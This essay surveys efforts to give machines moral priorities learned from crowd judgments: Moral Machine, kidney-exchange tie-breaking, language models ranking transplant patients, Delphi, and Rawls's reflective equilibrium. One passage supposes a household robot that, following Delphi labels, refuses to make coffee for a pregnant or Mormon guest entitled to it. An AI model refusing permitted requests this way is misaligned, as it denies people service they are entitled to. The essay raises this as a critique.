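The researchers tried several rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a separate preference model for each of 197 countries, and a single combined model on 100 answers from each country. They then created 100 decisions with 100 options each, choosing options on which the countries disagreed. For each decision, they counted the option that a country's model ranked highest as that country's one vote.

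The combined model chose the most popular option in 84% of the decisions, so it mostly followed the largest bloc, even though every country had contributed equally to its training. The five proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and left the less satisfied countries better off. These results suggest that averaging weights isn't the only method that favors the majority. Delphi and the Scruples models also learn from pooled votes, so they may favor majority views too.

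The countries mostly agreed when options were drawn at random, so the experiment shows the difference at its largest. "Satisfaction" here means agreement with a country's model, and nobody asked the people themselves. Chandak and colleagues caution that their results don't show such models are ready for use.

Taking turns seems reasonable for a company that gives to a different charity each year. But in a car crash, it could make a pedestrian's survival depend on which voters had lost out in earlier crashes.

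### Learning priorities for kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's comparisons much more narrowly, only to break ties in a kidney exchange. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors with one another. A program looks for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney, and there are often ties. For example, if patient B can trade with either A or C, but not both, the tie-break determines whether A or C gets a kidney.

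The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a policy for allocating kidneys should and should not consider. The most popular were age, health problems related to behavior, and other health problems. The researchers turned each into a choice between two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Combining these values gives eight possible patients. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of these patients.

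Because the survey described patients only by these attributes, the resulting priorities could not depend directly on other traits, such as race. The judgments of a model that reads free text can depend on such traits, as the public showed by entering groups of people into Delphi's relative mode.

Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model in its ratio form, where each patient has a positive score p and

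P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A 30-year-old light drinker with no other illness has a score of 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission has 0.236, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission has 0.003. The model predicts that 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues warn that the scores don't make saving the first patient more than four times as important as saving the second. They also refuse to use the scores to decide, for example, between two patients of one kind and three of another, because the survey didn't include choices between different numbers of patients.

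In simulations of a five-year period, the exchange matched about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. But when it used them, it matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst. Almost all of the effect was on patients and donors whose blood types made them hard to match.

The exact scores made little difference. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the same order, the exchange treated each kind of patient almost the same as before. This is partly because all the tied solutions give a kidney to the same number of patients, so adding a constant to every score raises every total equally and can't change which solution wins. Tie-breaking is therefore an unusually safe use of learned scores.

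### Language models and contested cases

A hospital could ask a language model which patient should get the kidney instead of fitting scores to people's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models released in 2024 and 2025 questions from three earlier studies, including Freedman's, and compared the models' answers with those of the original human participants.

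The models usually agreed with people in easy cases. Of Freedman's eight patients, they ranked the same two highest and the same two lowest as people did. But people generally put age ahead of drinking habits, and many models did the reverse. Some models were also much more rigid than people, in effect following a strict ranking of priorities. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, no matter what else differed. People made exceptions, sometimes choosing an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

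The gap was widest in the cases that Boerstler and colleagues designed to be controversial. Most models often chose the patient most people rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterward, and less weight to time spent on the waiting list.

The models' answers also seldom indicated doubt. In 14 questions about age, drinking and dependents, people chose against the majority 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people chose it far more often than any of the models did. Rewording that option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

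Asking one model the same question many times isn't quite like asking many people once, because one person with settled views would also give the same answer every time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the model's lack of variation matters because a hospital using a single model would get that model's answer in every case. However, they asked the models to make the decision rather than predict how people would vote.

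The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% on the same data. Since this much simpler method did just as well, disagreement among the participants may limit accuracy here as it does on the Scruples pairs.

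The models had more trouble learning when to predict a coin flip. After fine-tuning on data that included coin flips, they predicted them much more often, but mostly in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A planner that called a human whenever such a model predicted a coin flip would often call at the wrong time.

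### Delphi inside other systems

Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to guide a program that writes five-sentence stories. Given the first sentence, a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2 writes five candidates for the next one. Delphi scores the story so far with each candidate added, giving a positive, a neutral and a negative score. The program subtracts the negative score from the positive one and keeps the candidate with the highest result. If several results are above 0.999, it picks one of those candidates at random. It repeats this until the story is complete.

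The researchers generated stories from 100 opening sentences and asked people to rate them. They compared these stories with others chosen by a program that detects positive emotion, and with others produced by beam search and greedy decoding, two standard methods that select text only for its probability.

| What people rated | Delphi | Positive emotion | Beam search | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
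| Care | 51.3 | 39.3 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| Fairness | 36.3 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 28.7 |
| Loyalty | 36.7 | 32.0 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Sanctity | 43.7 | 39.0 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Effect on the characters | 64.2 | 51.0 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| Language quality | 63.6 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 55.0 |

Delphi's stories had the highest moral ratings in every category, by 12% to 31% over the best alternative, and their language was about as good as that of the alternatives. Only the improvements in care and in the effect on the characters were statistically significant against all three alternatives. Some of the gain may come from avoiding nonsense. In one beam-search story that Jiang and colleagues call morally questionable, a mother is married to her own son, which looks more like a mistake about who the characters are than a moral lapse.

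The program chooses among candidates by having Delphi judge each one separately, rather than using Delphi's relative mode to compare them. This works when at least one candidate is acceptable. If none is, the scores may not show which is worst, because a story about stealing a bicycle and a story about murder could both score close to −1.

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) applies Delphi to text games, in which players type commands to move through a story. The agents that play these games learn by reinforcement, so they come to repeat whatever earns points, and a game can award points for harmful acts. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi's role as a value prior, a built-in preference for actions people find acceptable.

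Across 14 of the games, the agent, called GALAD, had an average harm score of 1.64, compared with 3.08 for a reduced version, GALAD−. It did less harm in 13 of the 14 games and had a higher average completion score (3.5 compared with 2.9). If the reduced version lacks anything besides Delphi, these differences may not be entirely due to Delphi.

A third version had an oracle, which normally means access to the correct answers, in this case about which actions are harmful. Its average harm score was only 0.52, and its completion score was 3.3, nearly as high as GALAD's. If this oracle worked that way, most of the harm that GALAD still did came from failing to recognize harmful actions, and GALAD could have avoided it while making nearly as much progress in the games.

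### Turning scores into violation costs

The story program only has to pick one candidate at a time, but a planner like the vacuum robot's has to add up the violations in a whole plan. It therefore needs a number for each norm violation, called a violation cost. The severity scores of a Bradley-Terry model don't work as violation costs.

Suppose a model gives lying a score of 1.0, breaking a promise 1.6 and injuring someone 3.0, where higher scores are morally worse. One plan involves two lies and a broken promise, and the other involves one injury. The first adds up to 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.6 = 3.6 and the second to 3.0, so a planner that picks the lower total chooses the plan that injures someone.

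Subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves the differences between scores the same, so the model still predicts that 88% of people will judge injury worse than lying and that 80% will judge it worse than breaking a promise. But the first plan's total is now 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.1 = 2.1 and the second's is 2.5, so the planner chooses the first plan instead, lying and breaking the promise.

Comparisons between single actions can't show which set of scores is right, because both sets predict the same votes. Subtracting a constant c from every score lowers a plan's total penalty by c for each violation in it, which favors plans with more violations. In this example, the choice reverses when c passes 0.3. If c is greater than 1.0, lying has a negative penalty, and the planner could improve any plan by adding pointless lies.

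A researcher could avoid this problem by using the ratio form from the kidney study, where each cost is e raised to the power of the severity score. Subtracting a constant from the severity scores then divides every cost by the same number, which can't change the planner's choice. But the votes don't show that costs should take this form either. Freedman and colleagues raise the possibility of using the square roots of their scores instead, which would keep the patients in the same order but change the result here.

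| Cost of each violation | Lie | Broken promise | Injury | Two lies and a broken promise | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score s | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | Injury |
| s − 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Lies and broken promise |
| eˢ | 2.7 | 5.0 | 20.1 | 10.4 | Lies and broken promise |
| Square root of eˢ | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Injury |

All four sets of penalties rank the three wrongs in the same order, but they differ in how much worse they make one wrong than another. The votes measure only how many people agree on the order.

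Two acts can have very different severity scores because people agree on which is worse, even if they think it is only slightly worse. For example, nearly everyone would say that keeping a friend waiting for ten minutes is worse than for five, that 15 minutes is worse than ten, and so on. If 95% agree at each step, each adds about 3 points to the severity score. After ten steps, being 55 minutes late would score about 30 points higher than being five minutes late, while injury scores only 2 points higher than lying. The scores would also spread out if annotators answered more carefully, even if their moral views stayed the same.

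### What extra data would help

The most direct remedy is to ask people about combinations, such as whether two lies and a broken promise are worse than one injury, and fit a model that adds up the severity scores of the acts in each combination. With the original scores, the model would predict that 65% of people find the combination worse, because its total is 3.6 and the injury's score is 3.0. Subtracting 0.5 from each act's score would change these to 2.1 and 2.5, and the prediction to 40%. Since the two sets of scores predict different votes, researchers can use the answers to tell which set fits better.

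Such questions would also test whether the moral penalties for separate acts can be added together. A second lie told to cover up the first may seem less serious than a new lie to someone else. Breaking the same promise every week may seem worse than the sum of the individual breaches. In either case, a planner that adds a fixed penalty for each act would misrepresent people's views, however well researchers chose the penalties.

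Judgments of single actions can help set the zero point for penalties. An action that people consider perfectly acceptable should have a penalty of zero, and researchers can measure other penalties from there. Delphi's training data contain many such judgments. These judgments don't determine the sizes of penalties above zero, so they can't replace questions about combinations. Ratings on a scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong" give some information about size, but people may not treat the steps on the scale as equal.

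Questions about risk could show how many times worse people consider one outcome than another. The vacuum robot's designers set the penalty for injuring someone at 200 times the penalty for damaging the robot. If people judged a 1-in-200 chance of injuring someone to be as bad as damaging the robot for certain, their answers would support that ratio. Planners need to handle risk anyway, since the outcome of an action is rarely certain. However, people may not have stable views about such small probabilities.

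A planner could also describe each complete plan in words and have a model compare the descriptions, rather than adding up a penalty for each action. The comparison could then reflect how the violations in a plan relate to one another. But the Scruples pairs are short phrases about single actions, so a model trained on them may do badly on whole plans. Planning programs also often build a plan one step at a time and discard bad beginnings early, which is much easier when each step has its own penalty.

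## Whether learned majority judgment should set a machine's moral priorities

Even if a model predicted every comparative judgment correctly, it would still be an open question whether a robot should act on its predictions. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Machines sometimes have to choose between wrongs, so they need a ranking.
2. Designers should not impose a ranking of their own.
3. The judgments of a large crowd are the fairest source available.
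4. Models can predict those judgments well.

Noothigattu and colleagues make nearly all of this argument about self-driving cars. Jiang and colleagues accept something like each premise but reject the conclusion, at least for Delphi.

### Testing the premises

The vacuum robot facing broken glass supports the premise that machines need a ranking, since each of its options breaks a norm. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, think designers can often avoid the need for one. They note that seat belts prevent injuries without any understanding of ethics. Similarly, a vacuum robot tough enough to pick up glass would avoid the dilemma. But designers can't foresee every conflict, and handing the choice to a human can also break a norm, since an alarm from the robot would interrupt the phone call.

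Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why designers shouldn't write the ranking themselves. One is that machines are bad at applying abstract rules when norms conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. This reason has weakened because current language models follow written principles far better than those of 2021 did. The other is that people haven't agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who programmed principles into a machine would be imposing their own values on everyone else.

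Learning from a crowd reduces the designers' influence but doesn't remove it. For Dilemmas, researchers chose the forum, the workers, the vetting and the question. Letting the majority decide is another moral choice, since a rule that protected minorities would sometimes give a different answer. In the journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that complete neutrality may be impossible and claim only to minimize the role of researchers' own values. Even if designers shouldn't set a robot's moral priorities, legislators, regulators and the robot's owner could each set some of them instead of a crowd.

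Whether crowd judgments are the fairest source of moral priorities depends on who gives them and under what conditions. The annotators are not representative of the public, and models trained on their answers have shown bias against some groups. The annotators also judged short texts, and Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted in virtual reality than when they read about them. Even so, ranking two wrongs by the judgments of several hundred strangers is probably fairer than using one engineer's preference.

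The best models match the annotators' majority on about 78% of pairs, but a planner also needs a penalty for each violation, which the votes don't provide. Some verdicts also aren't about morality. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" if you're allergic to soy, and returns "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you're pregnant and for drinking it if you're Mormon. The first two answers are about health and the third is about a religious rule. A household robot that treated all three as moral wrongs might refuse to make coffee for a pregnant or Mormon guest who had every right to drink it.

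### From what people judge to what a machine should do

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all four premises were true, because the premises are only about what most people judge worse. To reach a conclusion about what a machine ought to do, the argument needs a fifth premise, that a machine ought to avoid whatever most people judge worse.

One defense of this premise is that crowds tend to be right. Jiang and colleagues mention, without endorsing it, a version that moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, could use. When many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is often closer to the truth than a typical guess, and averaging moral judgments might work the same way. Talat and colleagues argue against this comparison using a similar example, in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox and their average came very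 close. An ox has a single weight that anyone can check on a scale, and Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality as the same kind of question.

A realist could reply that a moral claim can be true even if nobody can check it. Averaging still removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of judging a certain pair correctly, independently of the others. A majority of five people will be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, those figures fall to 32% and about 2%. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. Without an independent way to check the answer, nobody can tell from the votes alone whether a larger crowd is making it better or worse.

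Supporters could instead defend majority judgment as democratic, since people who live with machines should have a say in how they behave. Talat and colleagues describe a model that derives norms from existing judgments as "populism without democracy". Such a model relies on majority opinion, but nobody debates or takes part in a decision. In a referendum, voters know what they are deciding, can hear arguments from both sides, and can campaign to reverse the result. The Scruples annotators said, for example, whether hushing a toddler was worse than garnishing someone's eggs, and it would be a stretch to count that as a vote on how household robots should behave.

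Noothigattu and colleagues make a more modest case for using public opinion, as a stopgap until philosophers agree. This avoids claiming that the majority is right, but the stopgap still has to be better than alternatives such as following the law or stopping to ask someone. Their design partly accounts for this, because the car uses the predicted votes only as a last resort.

### The critique by Talat and colleagues, and the replies

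Many early critics of Delphi collected its offensive answers. Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the project would be misguided even if Delphi's answers improved. In 2022 they extended the argument to any model that outputs moral judgments about text, calling such models "unsafe at any accuracy". Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of the first Delphi paper.

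Talat and colleagues argue that if a model fits its training data and predicts new examples well, we can expect its answers to resemble a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken when they supplied it, but we can't expect it to have learned ethics in general. Jiang and colleagues largely agree. They call Delphi a snapshot of its training data and say researchers will have to keep updating such models as societies change. They also see an advantage in this dependence on the data, because researchers could train models on data from different countries and compare them.

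In 2025, Jiang and colleagues suggested, more optimistically, that machines could learn the moral norms nearly everyone accepts. They cited research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. For widely shared norms, it would matter less whose answers the model learned from. But such norms are of limited help in ranking wrongs, because people everywhere may agree that breaking promises and damaging other people's property are wrong, yet disagree about which is worse.

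Talat and colleagues also argue that a model that outputs moral judgments can't be purely descriptive, because calling an action wrong means saying how people should behave, whatever the researchers intended. Jiang and colleagues respond by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions around the world since 1981. The survey's staff report what most people in a country think without endorsing it, and Jiang and colleagues want readers to interpret Delphi's outputs the same way.

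The comparison with surveys fits some outputs better than others. A survey reports what share of people in a given country and year gave an answer. Delphi's output is just "it's wrong". The Scruples demo is closer to a survey because it gives a number for each action and attributes the prediction to the average Mechanical Turk user. Both kinds of output stop being purely descriptive once a planner acts on them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to condemn an action if they believe most others avoid it. Reports of majority opinion, whether from surveys or Delphi, can therefore unintentionally strengthen that opinion.

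Another objection is about disagreement. Researchers who describe people's opinions should expect conflicting judgments, but Talat and colleagues argue that conflicting prescriptions are "incommensurable". If one person says an action is required and another says it is forbidden, nobody can follow both. Talat and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to praise a dataset for its diverse moral views and then derive a single set of norms from it.

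Jiang and colleagues call this argument "philosophically mistaken". A finished set of moral principles has to be consistent, but the judgments people start from can conflict. Scientists begin with measurements that disagree and correct them with better samples or theories. Moral philosophers similarly look for consistent principles behind conflicting intuitions.

This is a good reply to the claim that conflicting judgments can't lead to consistent principles. But it doesn't show that Delphi finds such principles, and Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way these philosophical methods require. Annotators split three to two over the hobby group and the concealed gun. A philosopher would ask why, for example whether they imagined different risks from the gun, whereas the majority label records only which answer got more votes.

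Talat and colleagues' last major worry is accountability. The annotators can answer for their own judgments, but they neither control nor know about the new ones a model produces from them, and the model itself can't be held accountable. Talat and colleagues note that European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but doubt that people could use it against a moral prediction made deep inside a larger system.

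In response, Jiang and colleagues reject using Delphi as a moral authority or a source of ethical advice. They say humans should decide whether, when and how to use such a model in automated decisions, and they support regulation to prevent misuse. In the journal version, they add that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide, and they leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor could advise people directly.

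This puts the responsibility on whoever deploys the model, which is reasonable but doesn't help someone who wants to challenge a decision. A court could hold a robot's manufacturer liable whether its priorities came from a model or from an engineer. But if an engineer had set a penalty of 5 for interrupting someone, a critic could find that number and argue that it should be 130, which isn't possible with Delphi because it contains no such number. Current models can at least generate reasons for their verdicts, but a user who wins the argument still needs someone with the power to change what the robot does.

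### What Rawls required of moral judges

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a large-scale version of a method that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls wanted a reasonable way to decide which of several conflicting interests should come first. In his method, the theorist collects the "considered judgments" of "competent judges", meaning judgments made under good conditions. The theorist then looks for principles that would lead to the same judgments, and tests those principles.

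The table compares Rawls's main requirements for judges and judgments with the way annotators compared the Scruples actions.

| Rawls's requirement | Scruples annotators |
|---|---|
| Normal intelligence and general knowledge | Most of them probably qualify |
| Knowledge of the facts of the case | Usually only a short phrase |
| Weighing reasons on each side and allowing for one's own biases | Unknown |
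| Imagining each person's interests as one's own | Difficult, because many phrases don't mention who was affected |
| Nothing to gain or lose from the verdict | Mostly met, because the stories are about strangers |
| A real and familiar conflict of interests | Partly met, but nobody had to choose between the two actions |
| Careful inquiry and a fair hearing for everyone involved | Not met |
| A feeling of certainty | Not recorded |
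| Agreement among competent judges, at different times | Not met by divided pairs, and not tested over time |
| No deliberate use of ethical principles | Probably met |

Requiring agreement would exclude much of the data, because only about a third of the pairs in Dilemmas would have a unanimous vote. Rawls set divided cases aside because it seemed unreasonable to be confident in a judgment that competent people dispute. Lourie and colleagues keep such cases because they want to predict disagreement.

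Rawls also insisted on defining a judge's competence without reference to what the judge decides. Otherwise, the judges' agreement with a principle would be poor evidence for it, because the way they were selected might have guaranteed that they agreed. The vetting for Scruples did what Rawls warned against, because it rated workers by how well their answers matched those of other workers.

The comparison favors crowds in some respects. Rawls thought that people of ordinary intelligence could be competent judges, rejected tests of competence based on race or class, and expected individual quirks to cancel out across many judges. Experts may not be much better than crowds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a study in which the order and framing of questions affected professional philosophers' judgments, even when they were experts on the topic.

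A larger difference is that Rawls wanted to derive from the judgments what he called an explication, a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases and reach the same verdicts. The principles have to be in ordinary language and should be as few as possible. Delphi can reproduce many verdicts, but nobody can read its 11 billion parameters as principles or apply them to a new case by hand.

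Rawls then gives four tests for a principle:

- It fits the considered judgments of competent judges.
- Competent judges come to accept it after open discussion and criticism.
- It settles disputed and new cases in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable.
- When it conflicts with some of their judgments, they decide on reflection that those judgments were mistaken.

Rawls observes that people often mistakenly blame others for traits they couldn't have avoided having. Many withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they accept. If a model trained to predict annotators' judgments gave the verdict they would reach after reflection, the scoring would count it as an error whenever they had originally given a different one.

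Rawls's 1951 method already allowed principles to overrule people's judgments, through its test about mistaken judgments. Jiang and colleagues instead describe that method as bottom-up, starting from judgments, and say that Rawls added top-down principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgments, looks for principles that fit them, and revises either one when they conflict. The process ends, at least for a while, when the two agree.

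Suppose a woman judges it worse to kill a cute bear than an ugly one. She also believes killing an animal is wrong because of what the animal loses, and an ugly bear loses just as much. She could give up the judgment or change the principle. If she learns that people tend to favor animals with babylike faces, she may decide her judgment was only a bias.

Philosophers distinguish narrow and wide versions of reflective equilibrium. The narrow version finds principles that organize the judgments someone already holds, and *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares it to a grammar, which describes how someone already speaks. In the wide version, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from other fields. They may then reject many of their initial judgments.

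Delphi doesn't revise moral principles to fit judgments about cases, or revise those judgments to fit principles. Jiang and colleagues write that it "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium" and offer it as a foundation for later work. Their hybrid systems go a little further. Delphi+ learned from extra judgments on topics the researchers chose for reasons of justice, and DelphiHYBRID adds verdicts from fixed moral rules. DelphiHYBRID can set aside a rule's verdict in one case, but it never revises the rule or changes how Delphi will judge the next case.

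A model of crowd judgments could still help people seeking reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a public version of the method in which a philosopher develops principles and tests them against the public's judgments of particular cases. These judgments provide an independent check because they don't come from the philosopher's theory. With a good model, a philosopher could quickly find cases where a proposed principle conflicts with common opinion, then ask real people about them. The philosopher could still conclude that common opinion was wrong.

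Careful reflection may lead different people to different equilibria, and Rawls accepted that even one person might reach more than one. This limits the reply to Talat and colleagues that people can get from conflicting judgments to consistent principles. Reflection might produce several sets of consistent principles, and someone would still have to choose which set a robot follows.

### Forecasting, flagging and deciding

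The objections apply more strongly to some uses of these models than to others, but people in this debate often treat three uses as one. A company might use a model to forecast whether customers will find a chatbot's reply rude, a system might flag a planned action for human review, or a robot might use the predictions to decide what to do.

| Objection | Forecasting | Flagging | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
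| The model only mimics the people sampled | Forecasts may fail for other groups | It misses wrongs that those people overlook | It imposes their views on everyone else |
| Its verdicts work as prescriptions | Weak, if the output names the population | Moderate, because flags affect what reviewers notice | Strong |
| Conflicting judgments don't merge | Not a problem if the output gives shares | Disagreement is a reason to flag | Someone has to choose a rule for settling conflicts |
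| Nobody is accountable | The person using the forecast is | The reviewer is, but only for flagged actions | Unclear unless the operator accepts responsibility |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a good use for a model like Delphi would be to alert people to intervene when someone tries to use an AI system for something like a call to violence. This requires judging each action on its own, because knowing that one action is worse than another doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

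A fairly accurate model can still raise mostly false alarms. Delphi is wrong about one action in fifteen when it only has to separate negative actions from the rest. Suppose a robot checks 1,000 planned actions, 10 of which are wrong, and Delphi makes errors at the same rate on both kinds. It would correctly flag about 9 of the 10, but also about 66 harmless actions. Seven in eight alarms would be false, and a reviewer might soon stop taking them seriously. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce false alarms, but Delphi would miss more of the wrong actions.

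### Proposals short of majority rule

One proposal is to keep the full distribution of labels instead of only the majority label. Jiang and colleagues list this among their open questions, asking whether machines could learn to express uncertainty or output a range of moral opinions. Keeping the distribution clearly improves forecasting, because a user can see, for example, that 40% of people would object. But a robot still has to choose one action, and if it always sides with the other 60%, it will make the same choices as a robot given only the majority label.

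The distribution becomes more useful if the robot asks a human when people are divided. Suppose that acting against the judgment of the person affected has a cost of 1, and that asking has a cost of c and settles the matter. If a share p of people favor the more popular option, choosing it has an average cost of 1 − p. The robot should therefore ask whenever

1 − p > c

If c is 0.2, the robot should ask whenever fewer than 80% of people agree. On pairs like those in Dilemmas, where opinion is spread fairly evenly, even a robot that predicted opinion perfectly would ask about 60% of the time. That is too often for a household robot, though many of its real choices would probably be less divisive. Designers could also make asking less of a burden, for example by having the owner settle common conflicts in advance.

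Deferring also requires a model that can recognize disagreement. The models that Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned were poor at the related task of predicting when a person would rather flip a coin. An even split in the output can also result from missing information. The robot should ask someone with the authority to choose if people disagree about the values at stake, or someone who knows the missing fact if the description left out an important one. In a crash, there is no time for a car to ask anyone.

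A robot that defers only when people disagree would still act on prejudices that nearly everyone shares. Fixed rights are meant to address this problem. The planner would first discard every option that violates a listed right, then use predicted judgments to rank the rest. Jiang and colleagues use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test Delphi, but a planner could use the same list to limit its options.

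Whoever chooses the list could impose their own values. Using a declaration that many governments have adopted reduces this risk, because its contents don't depend on a designer's personal opinion. Jiang and colleagues consider the declaration a minimal and broadly acceptable standard, though they accept that it excludes some views, such as support for slavery.

Applying the list of rights is harder than choosing it. The right to privacy doesn't specify whether a robot may enter a bedroom to check on someone who has stopped answering. If the planner relies on a model like Delphi to recognize violations, the model's biases can affect how the limits are applied, even though the limits were supposed to guard against them. When rights conflict, every option may violate at least one, so the planner would need a fallback, such as calling a human or using predicted judgments to choose the least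 serious violation.
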